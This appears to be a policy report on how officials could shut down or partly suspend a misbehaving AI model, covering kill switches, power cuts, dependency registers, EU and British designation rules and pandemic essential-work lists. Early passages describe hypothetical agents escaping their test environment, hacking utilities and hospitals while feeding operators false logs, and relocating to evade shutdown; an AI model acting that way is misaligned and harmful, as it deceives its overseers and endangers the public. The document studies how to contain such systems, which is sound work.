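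The right switch also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues think blocking internet addresses, restricting access or disabling a harness, the software that lets a model carry out tasks, could stop a malicious customer. An agent that had escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge might require several broader switches at once. They advise officials to find out where the incident comes from, which switch would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to verify that it worked. A register would help officials judge how disruptive each switch would be.

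### Why cutting the electricity is a last resort

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines whether American officials could stop an AI system by cutting its power. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court.

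The white paper sets out six responses to a system that has escaped control, with the power cut last:

1. The developer or the company deploying the system detects and monitors it.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects it from the network or revokes its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility.
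6. A utility or grid operator cuts the electricity.

Colgan and colleagues put the power cut last because it is the least precise and most costly response. It might also fail. Officials would have to find the right building, which is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. On-site backup power could then keep the machines running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection.

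In one hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space and power for their computers. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, while feeding the firm false logs. The developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no operational control over it or its hardware. Classifying the developer as protected or suspended would therefore not affect the agent.

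If Larkfield's bank also ran its fraud screening in that building, a successful power cut would stop the screening along with the agent. The electricity supply does not show which computer is doing what. Colgan and colleagues also accept that a power cut would probably fail if the agent could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials could detect it and issue an order.

Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic about the engineering, and consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centres. The two assessments are compatible, because the Brown paper is mainly about the difficulty of finding the right building, overcoming backup power and obtaining legal authority in time. A power cut is unsuitable for staged suspension because of those obstacles and because it is imprecise.

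### Finding out who depends on which model

An organisation can start with an inventory of its own systems. Taft advised government contractors to record where they used Claude, including in other companies' software, developer tools and "AI copilots". Contracts alone would not reveal all of these uses, because a company without an Anthropic contract can still run a supplier's product that sends requests to Claude. Boeing's defence division had no active contract with Anthropic when the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin in February to assess their reliance on Claude. For an inventory to be useful, suppliers must disclose the models they use and report when they change them.

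Public information about suppliers can fill some of the gaps. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began with 36 major model providers and searched the web for partnerships, deals and other links, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, producing a network of about 9,700 organisations. They checked 50 relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one was an established relationship wrongly recorded as proposed.

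The map can show indirect dependence. For example, it records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft's cloud service. It also shows a concentrated market, in which the most connected tenth of companies linked by AI models accounted for about 85 percent of the relationships. Across supply links of all kinds, 924 organisations were within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 were within two steps downstream of OpenAI.

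Those totals probably understate dependence by a wide margin, because private deals do not appear and few hospitals or water companies announce every software purchase. About 80 percent of the relationships, counted month by month, came from a single document. The map also records organisations but not how they use the models. It might show that Larkfield supplies a bank, but not whether the bank uses the model to screen payments or write advertisements. A regulator could use the map to decide which organisations to question, but would need more information to decide which ones to protect.

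Employees' own use of AI is harder to trace. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* draws on interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations reported unapproved use, and one participant put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people". Staff mostly used ChatGPT, and some used Claude for coding or Gemini for research. They drafted documents, looked up regulations and got help with code. Nobody reported unapproved autonomous agents or safety-critical use. These accounts come from managers, who may not know about all use in the field, but they suggest that most unapproved use would not belong on a register of essential uses.

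AI that comes with approved software is a greater concern for a register. Some participants in the same interviews said suppliers had switched on AI features before anyone at the organisation had assessed them. Larkfield's network company acquired its planning assistant this way. Its managers might honestly leave the assistant out of their answers to a regulator's questionnaire, because they bought maintenance software and never knowingly bought an AI model. Network monitoring can reveal employees' visits to ChatGPT, but it may miss a feature that contacts a model from the supplier's servers.

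None of these works matches particular critical services to the models behind them. The nearest evidence for finance is an older survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in November 2024, which found that about three quarters of British financial firms used AI. Roughly a sixth of their uses relied on foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. An official could not tell from these figures which payment systems would fail if one model stopped.

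### From a list of dependencies to priorities

Once an organisation has found its dependencies, it has to decide which ones matter. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a five-step method based on British financial regulation, which already requires firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance (the greatest disruption they can accept) for each. Shelby argues that a model can be accurate, fair and well documented and still leave a firm helpless when the model stops.

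The firm first lists every AI component behind each important service, including those inside purchased products. It then rates each one on how critical it is and whether it can be replaced. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback. The ratings produce four tiers, shown here with examples from the Larkfield case.

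| Tier | Dependency | What the firm should do | Larkfield example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly critical and irreducible | Plan for loss of the supplier, inform the board and try to create a fallback | Fraud screening, if the bank has scrapped its older software |
| 2 | Highly critical but degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback | Emergency translation, while interpreters remain available |
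| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Contain it and watch for growing importance | A maintenance summary that staff can no longer produce by hand |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Monitor it in the ordinary way | Consumer chat |

A use can change tiers even if the model stays the same. If the call centre cancelled its contract for interpreters, emergency translation would move from tier 2 to tier 1. A register therefore needs to record the state of the fallback as well as the use and the model.

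In the third step, the firm sets limits on wrong answers as well as on lost service. Shelby is concerned about "silent degradation", in which a model keeps responding on time but becomes less accurate. This could also happen during a staged suspension. If Larkfield moved the bank to an older version, the fraud screen might appear to work normally while approving many more fraudulent payments. The bank would have to decide beforehand how many errors it could accept and measure them after the switch, which is difficult when the supplier can change the model without notice.

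The fourth step is to test the fallback. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Human staff count as a fallback only if the organisation still employs enough of them and they practise working without the AI. The final step is to add up the organisation's dependence on each supplier. In one of Shelby's three illustrative cases, a financial firm uses one frontier model for a customer-service assistant, internal productivity tools and analysing new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but an outage would stop all of them at once.

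Suppose, using invented numbers, that Larkfield's bank would need 40 extra staff to replace the assistant, 30 to replace the document analysis and 20 to replace the productivity tools, and that it has 60 to spare. It could cope with losing any one use, but it would need 90 people to replace all three. If each use is rated separately, each appears to have an adequate fallback, because every rating counts the same 60 people.

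Shelby recommends treating such a supplier as a possible "critical third party", a British legal status for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Protecting everything the supplier provides would repeat the problem of labelling the developer, and it may be unnecessary. If only the assistant stayed on, the bank would need 50 extra staff to cover the other two uses, and it has 60. A regulator could therefore register each use separately, examine the combined effect of losing each supplier, and protect only enough uses to keep that effect manageable.

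Shelby has applied the method only to stylised examples, and the ratings depend on firms' own judgements. Firms also cannot see one another's plans. Ten banks might each have a sound plan to switch to the same rival model, even though its supplier has capacity for only two of them.

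## Tests for calling a use essential

Shelby's method leaves each firm to judge which of its own services are critical, but governments already make similar judgements about whole organisations. European Union (EU) countries identify the power companies, hospitals and water suppliers whose failure would badly disrupt society, and financial authorities in the EU and Britain designate critical technology companies that many banks use. The laws behind these decisions weren't written with AI shutdowns in mind, but they show what officials consider when they call something critical.

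### How EU countries identify critical organisations

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), known as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. It covers 11 sectors, including energy, transport, drinking water, health and digital infrastructure. Its *Article 6 Identification of critical entities* (2022) gave each country until July 17, 2026 to identify its critical entities. An organisation qualifies only if it provides an essential service, it operates and has its critical infrastructure in that country, and an incident that stopped it would cause significant disruption.

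Article 7 lists what governments must consider when they decide whether a disruption would be significant:

- the number of users who rely on the service;
- how far other sectors depend on it;
- how badly, and for how long, an incident would affect the economy, society, the environment, public safety or health;
- the organisation's market share;
- the area affected, and how isolated it is;
- how important the organisation is to keeping up a sufficient level of service, given the alternatives.

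The directive gives these factors no weights, so two countries could consider all six and still disagree about similar hospitals. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines and reporting template* (2025) encourages governments to count people who rely on a service indirectly. It also encourages them to adjust any numerical threshold if the users are elderly, disabled or children, if they need the service at a critical moment, or if they are few but depend on it heavily, as a health-care provider might.

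The Commission treats market share with caution. Losing a large supplier may do little harm if customers can easily switch, while a whole sector may need something that only one small supplier sells. Governments should judge an alternative by its accessibility, speed, quality and cost. The Commission generally considers a disruption more significant if users have no viable alternative, however many users there are.

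An AI developer could easily fall outside the directive because its critical infrastructure must be in the country making the decision, wherever the developer is based. If a French hospital's requests go to servers in Virginia, the developer does not qualify in France, however much the hospital relies on it. The directive's list of digital infrastructure includes cloud companies and data centres but has no separate category for AI developers. Countries can add other kinds of organisation under their own laws. The hospital could also qualify, and would then have to assess its dependence on other sectors.

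### Technology suppliers that many banks share

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers technology suppliers to banks, insurers and other financial firms. To decide whether a supplier is critical under Article 31, the EU's financial supervisors consider how much a large-scale failure of the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the value of their assets. They also consider how important those firms are to the financial system, and how much the firms rely on the supplier for critical functions, directly or through a subcontractor. Finally, they consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, either because it has few rivals or because moving data and work elsewhere would be slow, costly or risky.

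Counting indirect reliance is important for AI because a bank often reaches a model through another company's software. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), one of the three supervisors, explains in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) that the supervisors get their information from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. These registers include private contracts, which are missing from Cen and colleagues' map. The supervisors notify each supplier they consider critical, and it can reply with a reasoned statement, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds that a supplier they have not chosen can apply to be designated critical.

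Britain has a shorter test, described in HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them. The statute does not list market share or substitutability as separate factors.

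The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the financial regulators. It writes to the company, normally allows three months for a reply, and expects to decide within another three. It designates the company as a whole but specifies in its letter which services are material, and the regulators oversee only those. A register of AI uses could work the same way, naming the developer so that officials know whom to call, and limiting any protection to the uses listed under its name.

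The procedure is thorough but slow. Parliament created the regime in 2023, and MLex's *UK 'critical third parties' regime to mark one year* reported that it was about to reach its first anniversary without any designations. The first designations took effect in July 2026. Six months for each decision may be reasonable for a cloud company that banks will use for a decade, but the model behind an AI use might change twice while officials assessed that use.

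### Functions that must outlast a failing bank

The failure of a large bank poses a problem closer to staged suspension, because the authorities may want to close most of the bank but keep its payments running. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, therefore issued guidance in 2013 that classifies functions a bank performs for others, such as processing payments, taking deposits and holding securities for clients.

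The authorities first estimate what would happen if a function suddenly stopped. They then check whether other providers in the market could take over in time. Finally, they consider whether the bank provides enough of the function for its failure to matter. The guidance also covers shared services, such as computer systems, that critical functions need.

The same steps work for Larkfield, an invented developer. Suppose its emergency translation product handles 100 calls a day at one regional centre, and telephone interpreters across the country could take 300 extra calls a day. Losing the product would slow callers down, but every caller would eventually reach an interpreter. If 50 centres each used the product in the same way, interpreters could replace it for only 300 of the 5,000 daily calls.

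The four schemes count different things:

| | EU directive on critical entities | DORA | British critical third parties | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or users | Number of users, direct and indirect | Number of financial firms and value of their assets | Number and type of financial firms | Customers and markets that need the function |
| Dependent sectors | Other sectors on the directive's list | Financial firms' critical functions | Essential activities | The financial system and wider economy |
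| Duration | A listed factor | Not a separate criterion | Not a separate criterion | Assumes a sudden stop |
| Market share | A listed factor | Part of substitutability | Not listed in the statute | Share of the function the bank provides |
| Substitutability | A listed factor | A separate criterion | Not listed in the statute | Whether others could take over in time |

None of the three laws has a separate criterion for how soon harm would begin. This gap matters more in an emergency shutdown than when a regulator wants a company to prepare over several years, because the timing may determine whether officials can find a substitute before harm begins.

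### Designations by late 2026

On November 18, 2025, EU supervisors designated 19 suppliers under DORA, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the telecommunications company Orange (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). Britain began with four cloud companies, which are units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (UK Government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On November 17, 2026, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

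Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also build AI models, but the designations cover them as suppliers of cloud and other technology services to the financial sector. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore relies on both Amazon, which is designated, and Anthropic, which develops the model and is not designated.

Officials said at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the DORA criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps lead DORA oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* noted that more designations should follow in Britain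 as the Treasury finds suppliers that meet its criteria. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected major AI providers to be among the companies designated.

It is harder to tell whether any country has identified an AI developer under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Governments must tell the Commission how many critical entities they have identified in each sector, but the directive does not require them to publish the names.

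In September 2024 the British government added data centres as a class to its critical national infrastructure, which already included energy and water. The decision covers the buildings where AI models run but does not establish which models or uses inside them are important.

### What a designated company receives

Most of these labels come with duties. An organisation that an EU country identifies as critical has nine months to assess its risks. It must also adopt a resilience plan, appoint a liaison officer and report serious incidents within 24 hours of learning of them. The government must support it, for instance with guidance, training or exercises, and may provide money if state aid rules allow. Banks and digital infrastructure companies can receive this support but are exempt from the directive's main duties, because other EU laws impose similar ones.

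Under DORA, a lead overseer can demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations. British suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor reported that they must also test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. They may also have to pay for the supervision, as Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reported that the regulators were consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover their costs. British data centres mainly gained support, including a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the security agencies.

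None of these labels by itself exempts a company from a shutdown order or entitles it to keep receiving an AI service. The EU directive requires critical organisations to consider alternative supply chains so that they can recover when a supplier fails. Under DORA, if a designated supplier leaves a serious risk unresolved, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its service temporarily. They must first consider whether the interruption would endanger the firms' operations. H.R. 9917 has no such requirement for its emergency orders.

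The June 2026 order offers limited evidence of how much a label protects customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hosted Fable 5 and had been on the DORA list for seven months, but their customers lost the model along with everyone else. An EU label could not have bound the U.S. Commerce Department, so a European hospital that relies on an American developer would need protection that American officials recognised.

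### A test for individual AI uses

An existing label is still useful evidence. If a government has already identified a hospital as critical, officials don't need to debate its importance again. But the label covers the whole hospital, so they still need a test for each use of AI there. The definition of an essential use suggests four criteria: how severe the harm would be if the use stopped, how soon the harm would begin, how many people it would affect, and whether there is a substitute.

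Severity should include harm in other sectors. If a bank's fraud screening stops, the bank might block suspicious payments until staff can check them, and a pharmacy whose payment to its wholesaler is blocked might run out of medicine. Because severity already counts this harm, no separate criterion for dependent sectors is needed.

The time until harm begins depends on the date as well as the use. Suppose an employer uses an AI service to prepare wages due on the 25th of each month. A three-day shutdown starting on the 2nd would be a nuisance, but one starting on the 23rd might delay wages and leave some employees unable to pay their rent on time. Officials also need to estimate how long the shutdown will last. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, long enough for a use that seemed safe to interrupt on the first day to become urgent.

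The number of people affected should include those who don't use the AI service themselves, such as the pharmacy's customers. Market share can help officials estimate this number and judge whether rivals have enough capacity, but it describes the supplier rather than the use, so a company with 80 percent of the market for AI holiday planning would still have no essential use to register.

When judging substitutes, officials should assume that everyone using the model will look for one at once. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that shared AI components can expose otherwise independent infrastructure operators to the same failure, and that maps of physical connections may not reveal these links. For example, two power companies with no physical connection could lose their maintenance assistants at the same time if both rely on the same model.

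The EU guidelines also encourage governments to consider how likely a disruption is. This helps when a flood threatens one water company more than another. But every use of an AI model faces the same interruption if officials shut it down, so likelihood cannot help to rank those uses.

### Scoring emergency translation and the coding agent

A scoring scheme makes officials state how they compare one use with another. In the invented scheme below, a score of 5 means the strongest case for keeping a use running.

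| Score | Severity | Time until public harm begins | People affected | Lack of a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience | More than a month | Fewer than 1,000 | An equal substitute is ready |
| 2 | Recoverable loss of time or money | A week to a month | 1,000 to 10,000 | A slower or somewhat worse substitute is ready |
| 3 | Serious financial loss or minor injury | A day to a week | 10,000 to 100,000 | A substitute can serve about half of users |
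| 4 | Serious injury or loss of a basic necessity | An hour to a day | 100,000 to 1 million | A substitute can serve only a few users |
| 5 | Death | Less than an hour | More than 1 million | No substitute |

Suppose officials expect to suspend Larkfield's model for a week. Emergency translation gets 5 for severity, because a misunderstood caller could die, and 5 for time. At 100 calls a day, the suspension would affect about 700 callers, so translation gets 1 for people. It gets 2 for lack of a substitute because interpreters are available after a wait.

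The coding agent's users would lose time immediately, but the public would notice only when software repairs began to run late, so the agent gets 2 for both severity and time. It gets 5 for people, because thousands of companies use it to maintain products with millions of customers. If rival agents have room for only a few of those companies at short notice, the coding agent gets 4 for lack of a substitute.

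| Use | Severity | Time | People | Lack of a substitute | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency translation | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 50 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 80 |

The coding agent and emergency-call translation tie if officials add their scores, but the coding agent ranks far higher if they multiply them. Translation has one very low score, which lowers a product much more than a sum, because few people call an emergency centre in a foreign language in any one week.

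Multiplying and adding scores also rest on different assumptions about what a score means. On the scale for people, each extra point stands for roughly ten times as many people. Multiplying treats a 5 as five times a 1, although it represents at least a thousand times as many people. Adding avoids that error but lets a point gained on one criterion cancel a point lost on another. Under either method, the lost working time of enough programmers could outweigh a caller's death.

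A minimum severity score of 4 breaks the tie, because translation passes and the coding agent does not. Officials could then use the remaining scores to compare the uses that passed. The EU directive has a similar structure. It requires an organisation to meet all three of its main criteria, so a high result on one does not make up for failing another.

### Harms that the scores can hide

The result for translation depends heavily on the assumptions. Reasonable changes to them raise translation well above the coding agent, whose scores stay the same in each case below.

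| Assumption | Translation's scores | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre, one week | 5, 5, 1, 2 | 13 | 50 |
| One centre, two weeks (1,400 callers) | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 14 | 100 |
| One centre, one week, but interpreters arrive too late for most urgent calls | 5, 5, 1, 4 | 15 | 100 |
| Fifty centres counted as one use, one week | 5, 5, 3, 4 | 17 | 300 |

The case of the late interpreters shows why time and substitutes should not be scored separately. An interpreter who answers after five minutes is an adequate substitute for a caller reporting a stolen bicycle, but a caller whose father has stopped breathing needs help sooner and effectively has no substitute. Officials should compare the delay with the time until harm begins before they give a score. This comparison also determines whether translation counts as essential, since an adequate substitute would rule it out. A minimum score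 of 3 for lack of a substitute would exclude translation as first scored, even though it passed on severity.

Counting the 50 centres together makes the multiplied score six times as high, although the same callers would face the same danger whether the register had one entry or 50. Suppliers would therefore have a reason to prefer large entries. Officials could record each centre separately, so that its connection can be protected, but calculate the effect of losing all 50 together.

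The severity score also depends on whether officials rate a use by its average case or its worst one. Most emergency calls do not involve a threat to life, so a typical call might deserve only a 3, and translation would then fail the minimum. If officials score the worst case instead, they must do the same for the coding agent, which might deserve a 5 because the electricity network company could be using it to repair control software during a blackout. Every general-purpose tool could pass this way. The sensible response is to score that repair work as a separate use and leave the score for the coding agent's other uses unchanged.

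Counting the people who use a service puts small groups at a disadvantage. Callers who do not speak the local language are a minority almost everywhere, as are deaf people who rely on AI captions to speak to a doctor and patients whose rare disease only one hospital treats. An AI service for any of these groups will score low on the number of people it serves, even though some of them have fewer alternatives than everyone else. The Commission's advice on vulnerable users and isolated areas would help, but a single total score would not show whether officials had followed it.

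Officials could decide whether a use is essential without counting the people who depend on it. A use would qualify based on how severe the harm from losing it would be, how soon that harm would occur, and whether there is no substitute. Officials would consider numbers only when they could not keep every qualifying use running. The argument against this is that each connection left open may add some risk, and a connection serving seven people could add as much as one serving seven million. Officials who accept that argument will have to weigh numbers at some point, but under this approach they would first establish what each person stood to lose.

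A strict minimum severity score can exclude uses whose loss would severely harm some people. Suppose a shutdown delayed welfare payments to 10 million people for a week, and officials scored this as a serious financial loss, a 3. The use would fail the test, even though some recipients would be unable to buy food. Scoring the harm to the poorest tenth would raise the score to 4. The register should therefore record whose harm the officials scored and what evidence they used, next to the score itself.

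## What the pandemic lists of essential work show

The British Treasury can take six months to decide whether one technology supplier is critical to the financial system. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, governments had a few days to decide which parts of their economies could stay open. Their lists of essential work and the exemptions they granted show what happens when officials have to sort thousands of unfamiliar organisations in an emergency.

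### The federal list

The main American list was CISA's *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020). CISA, which would also handle AI shutdown orders under H.R. 9917, published the first version on March 19, 2020. It wrote the list with other federal agencies and the private sector, according to Crowell & Moring's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Issues Guidance on Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers*. The list named types of worker, not companies, in 14 sectors such as health care, food, energy and financial services. The level of detail was uneven, with 27 entries for energy and one for critical manufacturing.

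The guidance was only advice, because the states held the power to close businesses. Clouser McCann and Wood (2022) note in *The Political Economy of COVID-19 Policy Choices* that governors issued different orders at different times and often amended or replaced them.

CISA kept revising its list too. It released version 2.0 on March 28 to fill gaps in the first version, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *CISA updates guidance on essential workers in COVID-19 crisis*. It released further versions on April 17 and May 19. HSToday's *CISA Releases Update to Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers Guidance* reported that CISA added teachers in August, as communities debated whether to reopen schools.

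The purpose of the list also changed. CISA said the early versions were mainly meant to help essential workers reach their workplaces, while version 4.0 identified workers who needed special protection once they were there. When the first vaccines were scarce, CISA promoted version 4.0 again and said it could help planners allocate limited protective resources. These purposes call for different lists, because an engineer who runs a payment system from home does essential work but needs an early vaccine less than a nurse does.

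### Why the states' lists and the headcounts differed

Many states used the federal list to define essential businesses, according to Mayer Brown's *Essential Worker Exceptions From State Stay-at-Home Orders* (2020). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2020) compared the state orders and found that Alabama, Alaska and California had included the federal list and Arizona had not. Idaho adopted the list and added its own categories, according to another law firm, Jenner & Block (2020). The policy tracker MultiState counted 13 states that had written their own lists by mid-April.

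When a business did both essential and non-essential work, New York exempted only the parts necessary for the essential work, according to state guidance quoted in Farmers Market Coalition's *Essential Services*. An AI register that lists uses rather than customers would work the same way.

Pennsylvania sorted businesses by the industry codes that American statisticians use. Its first list allowed half of the 306 industry groups to keep their premises open. The governor's office wanted a narrower list than CISA's because infections were rising, according to the Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General's review of the state's closures and exemptions, *COVID-19 Business Waiver Request Program* (2021).

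The codes produced some odd results. Food trucks share a code with caterers, so they had to close even though restaurants could sell takeaway meals. On April 21, a month after the closures began, the four food truck businesses whose files the auditors checked got permission to trade. Car dealers also had to close. A legislator told the state about a nurse who had wrecked her car and had to go to Ohio to buy another.

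Estimates of how many people did essential work depend on whom researchers count, which version of the federal guidance they use, and whether they leave out industries that shut down anyway. Blau, Koebe and Meyerhofer (2020), in *Who are the Essential and Frontline Workers?*, found that the workers covered by the guidance made up a large share of the American labour force and broadly resembled it. They also counted a smaller group of frontline workers, who could not easily do their essential jobs from home. This group was on average less educated and worse paid.

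The gap can be wide even within one organisation. Suppose a water company has 100 employees, of whom 70 can work from home. Counting by industry gives 100 essential workers, while counting only frontline workers gives 30. A count of AI users would vary in the same way, because the number of organisations in critical sectors is a poor guide to how many of their AI uses are essential.

### Pennsylvania's waivers

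On March 19, 2020, Governor Tom Wolf ordered every Pennsylvania business that was not "life-sustaining" to close its premises. From March 20 to April 3 a business could ask for a waiver, but it had to stay closed while it waited. The state's economic development department expected a few thousand requests at most. It received 42,380, or about 2,800 a day, according to WITF's *Gov. Wolf's coronavirus business waiver program was flawed, secretive, Pa. auditor says* (2021).

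The department approved 7,492 applications and refused 17,077. It told another 14,168 applicants, a third of the total, that they did not need a waiver because the list already allowed their work. They probably applied because they could not understand the list. Most of the remaining applicants received a letter explaining the rules for their industry.

As many as 63 officials worked on the applications in a single day. They had no formal training, and the list changed three times while applications were open. They were told to refuse a waiver if they had any doubt. They did not have to record their reasons, and for 20,681 applications the database does not show who made the first decision. In the auditors' sample, a first answer took 5.7 days on average and 28 days at most.

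The department later identified 443 applications on which it had changed its answer on whether the business could operate. In another 80, the answer changed but the business could operate either way. Together these make up about 1.2 percent of all applications, although the department warned that its records might not include them all.

The auditors then studied 150 applications in detail. They considered the final answer reasonable in 103 cases and questionable in 45. In the other two cases, the business apparently never received an answer. One of these businesses had asked to make protective equipment, which was then in short supply, and the department had approved the request without telling the business. These figures are not an error rate for the whole programme, because the auditors chose 114 of the 150 from the applications whose answers had changed.

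Similar businesses often got different answers. The sample included 80 applications from nine industries that generally had to close, such as gyms, pet services and florists. For 54 of the applications, the first answer did not appear consistent with the answers given to other businesses in the same industry. It appeared consistent for 15, and the other 11 could not be compared.

The wording of an application mattered a great deal. Some pet groomers got approval after mentioning that they also sold pet food, and a massage business probably got it by saying that it treated health workers. A tobacco shop that also sold food kept its approval for 45 days. Officials became more sceptical as more applicants claimed to serve health workers, so those who claimed it early had a better chance. Applicants did not have to vouch for the accuracy of their statements until two days before the programme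 closed.

The questions were also vague. When applicants in the sample were asked how their business was life-sustaining, their answers ranged from three words to 897. One replied that it had to "Make ends meet". A large company with lawyers would have had a better idea of what officials wanted to hear.

A department spokesperson defended the staff, telling WITF that "every decision was made in a professional manner". The auditors acknowledged that officials had built the programme in a few days during a pandemic. Many of the faults came from that haste, and officials could have avoided some of them by writing the questions, training the reviewers and designing the database beforehand.

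### Italy's notifications

Italy let some businesses keep working before it checked whether they were essential. A decree of March 22, 2020 suspended industry and commerce except for activities on a list of industry codes. The government revised the list three days later, according to the Camera di Commercio di Lecce (2020), a local chamber of commerce. A firm outside the list could keep working if an essential service or supply chain depended on it. It only had to notify the prefect, who represents the central government in each province, and the prefect could later order it to stop if its claim proved wrong.

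Prefects reported 123,573 of these notifications in a survey by the Rome university Luiss, *Relazione periodica sullo stato delle province* (2022). They ordered 1,884 suspensions, about 1.5 percent. The interior ministry had counted 2,296 suspensions among 105,727 notifications by April 8, or 2.2 percent, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, il prefetto potrà sospendere aziende non in regola*. The counts may differ because some prefects did not answer the survey or because the ministry included other kinds of notification.

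| | Pennsylvania | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| While officials decided | The business stayed closed | The business stayed open |
| Requests | 42,380 applications in 15 days | 123,573 notifications |
| Result | 7,492 approvals and 17,077 refusals | 1,884 suspensions |
| Cost of a slow decision | A needed business might stay closed | An unneeded business might stay open |

The low suspension rate might mean that most Italian firms told the truth, or that prefects had no time to check. On April 8, 17 days after the decree, prefects were still reviewing 38,534 notifications, more than a third of the total. Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks, so a similar system for AI might have left many claims unchecked until the shutdown was nearly over.

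Prefects told Luiss that their main difficulty was the large number of notifications arriving at once. The prefect of Brescia alone received 17,145. Some prefects set up working groups with the police, and chambers of commerce helped them find out what each firm did. The finance police could search databases, examine documents and visit premises to check whether a claimed supply relationship existed.

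Some of the claims were weak. Prefects stopped firms that made doors and window frames, sold art objects or ran gaming venues. In Verona they sometimes suspended only part of a business and let it continue work that supported food supplies or health care.

Italy also had a separate rule for plants that could not safely stop, such as steelworks and chemical factories. They too could keep operating if they filed a notification. In Campania, the region around Naples, the firms that prefects suspended under this rule included restaurants, shops and amusement arcades. Businesses with no plausible claim apparently tried to use the rule because it required only a notification.

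Aerospace, defence and other strategic firms at first needed permission to work, and prefects granted 1,553 authorisations. The decree of April 10 let these firms start as soon as they gave notice. Giving AI users the same freedom during an emergency shutdown would be risky, since a criminal could give notice as easily as a hospital. But under the Pennsylvania system, the hospital might have waited most of a week. Checking claims before the emergency would avoid both problems for the users that officials already knew about.

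### Donations, connections and lobbying

In *Essential or Expedient?* (2021), political scientists Jesse Crosson and Srinivas Parinandi examined whether American governors favoured industries that had given them money. They compared the states' lists of essential work with donations to each governor's most recent campaign. They sorted both into 99 industry categories, which gave them nearly 5,000 pairs of governors and industries.

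The Good Authority article *Industries that gave to a governor's campaign were more likely to be declared essential* reports that donor industries received the essential label at a 10 percent higher rate than similar industries that had not donated. The difference remained when the analysis accounted for six other factors, including the governor's party and the number of COVID-19 cases in the state.

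Donations seemed to matter only for industries that the federal guidance did not cover. Crosson and Parinandi suggest that governors who followed national advice were less likely to be blamed for a closure, so they could worry less about politics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, read the study as showing that donations mattered with or without federal guidance. If Crosson and Parinandi's account is right, clear national criteria for AI uses might reduce favouritism as well as confusion.

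The evidence is preliminary and does not prove that donations influenced governors' decisions. An industry might donate to a governor who already values it, and a governor might protect an industry because it employs many people in the state.

Political connections also seem to have helped companies outside the United States. Kubinec, Lee and Tomashevskiy (2021), in *Politically connected companies are less likely to shutdown due to COVID-19 restrictions*, surveyed 2,735 employees and managers in Ukraine, Egypt and Venezuela in the summer of 2020 and found that companies with political connections were less likely to close. The online survey relied on what employees and managers reported. A company that stayed open may also have had no exemption, if officials chose not to enforce the rules against it.

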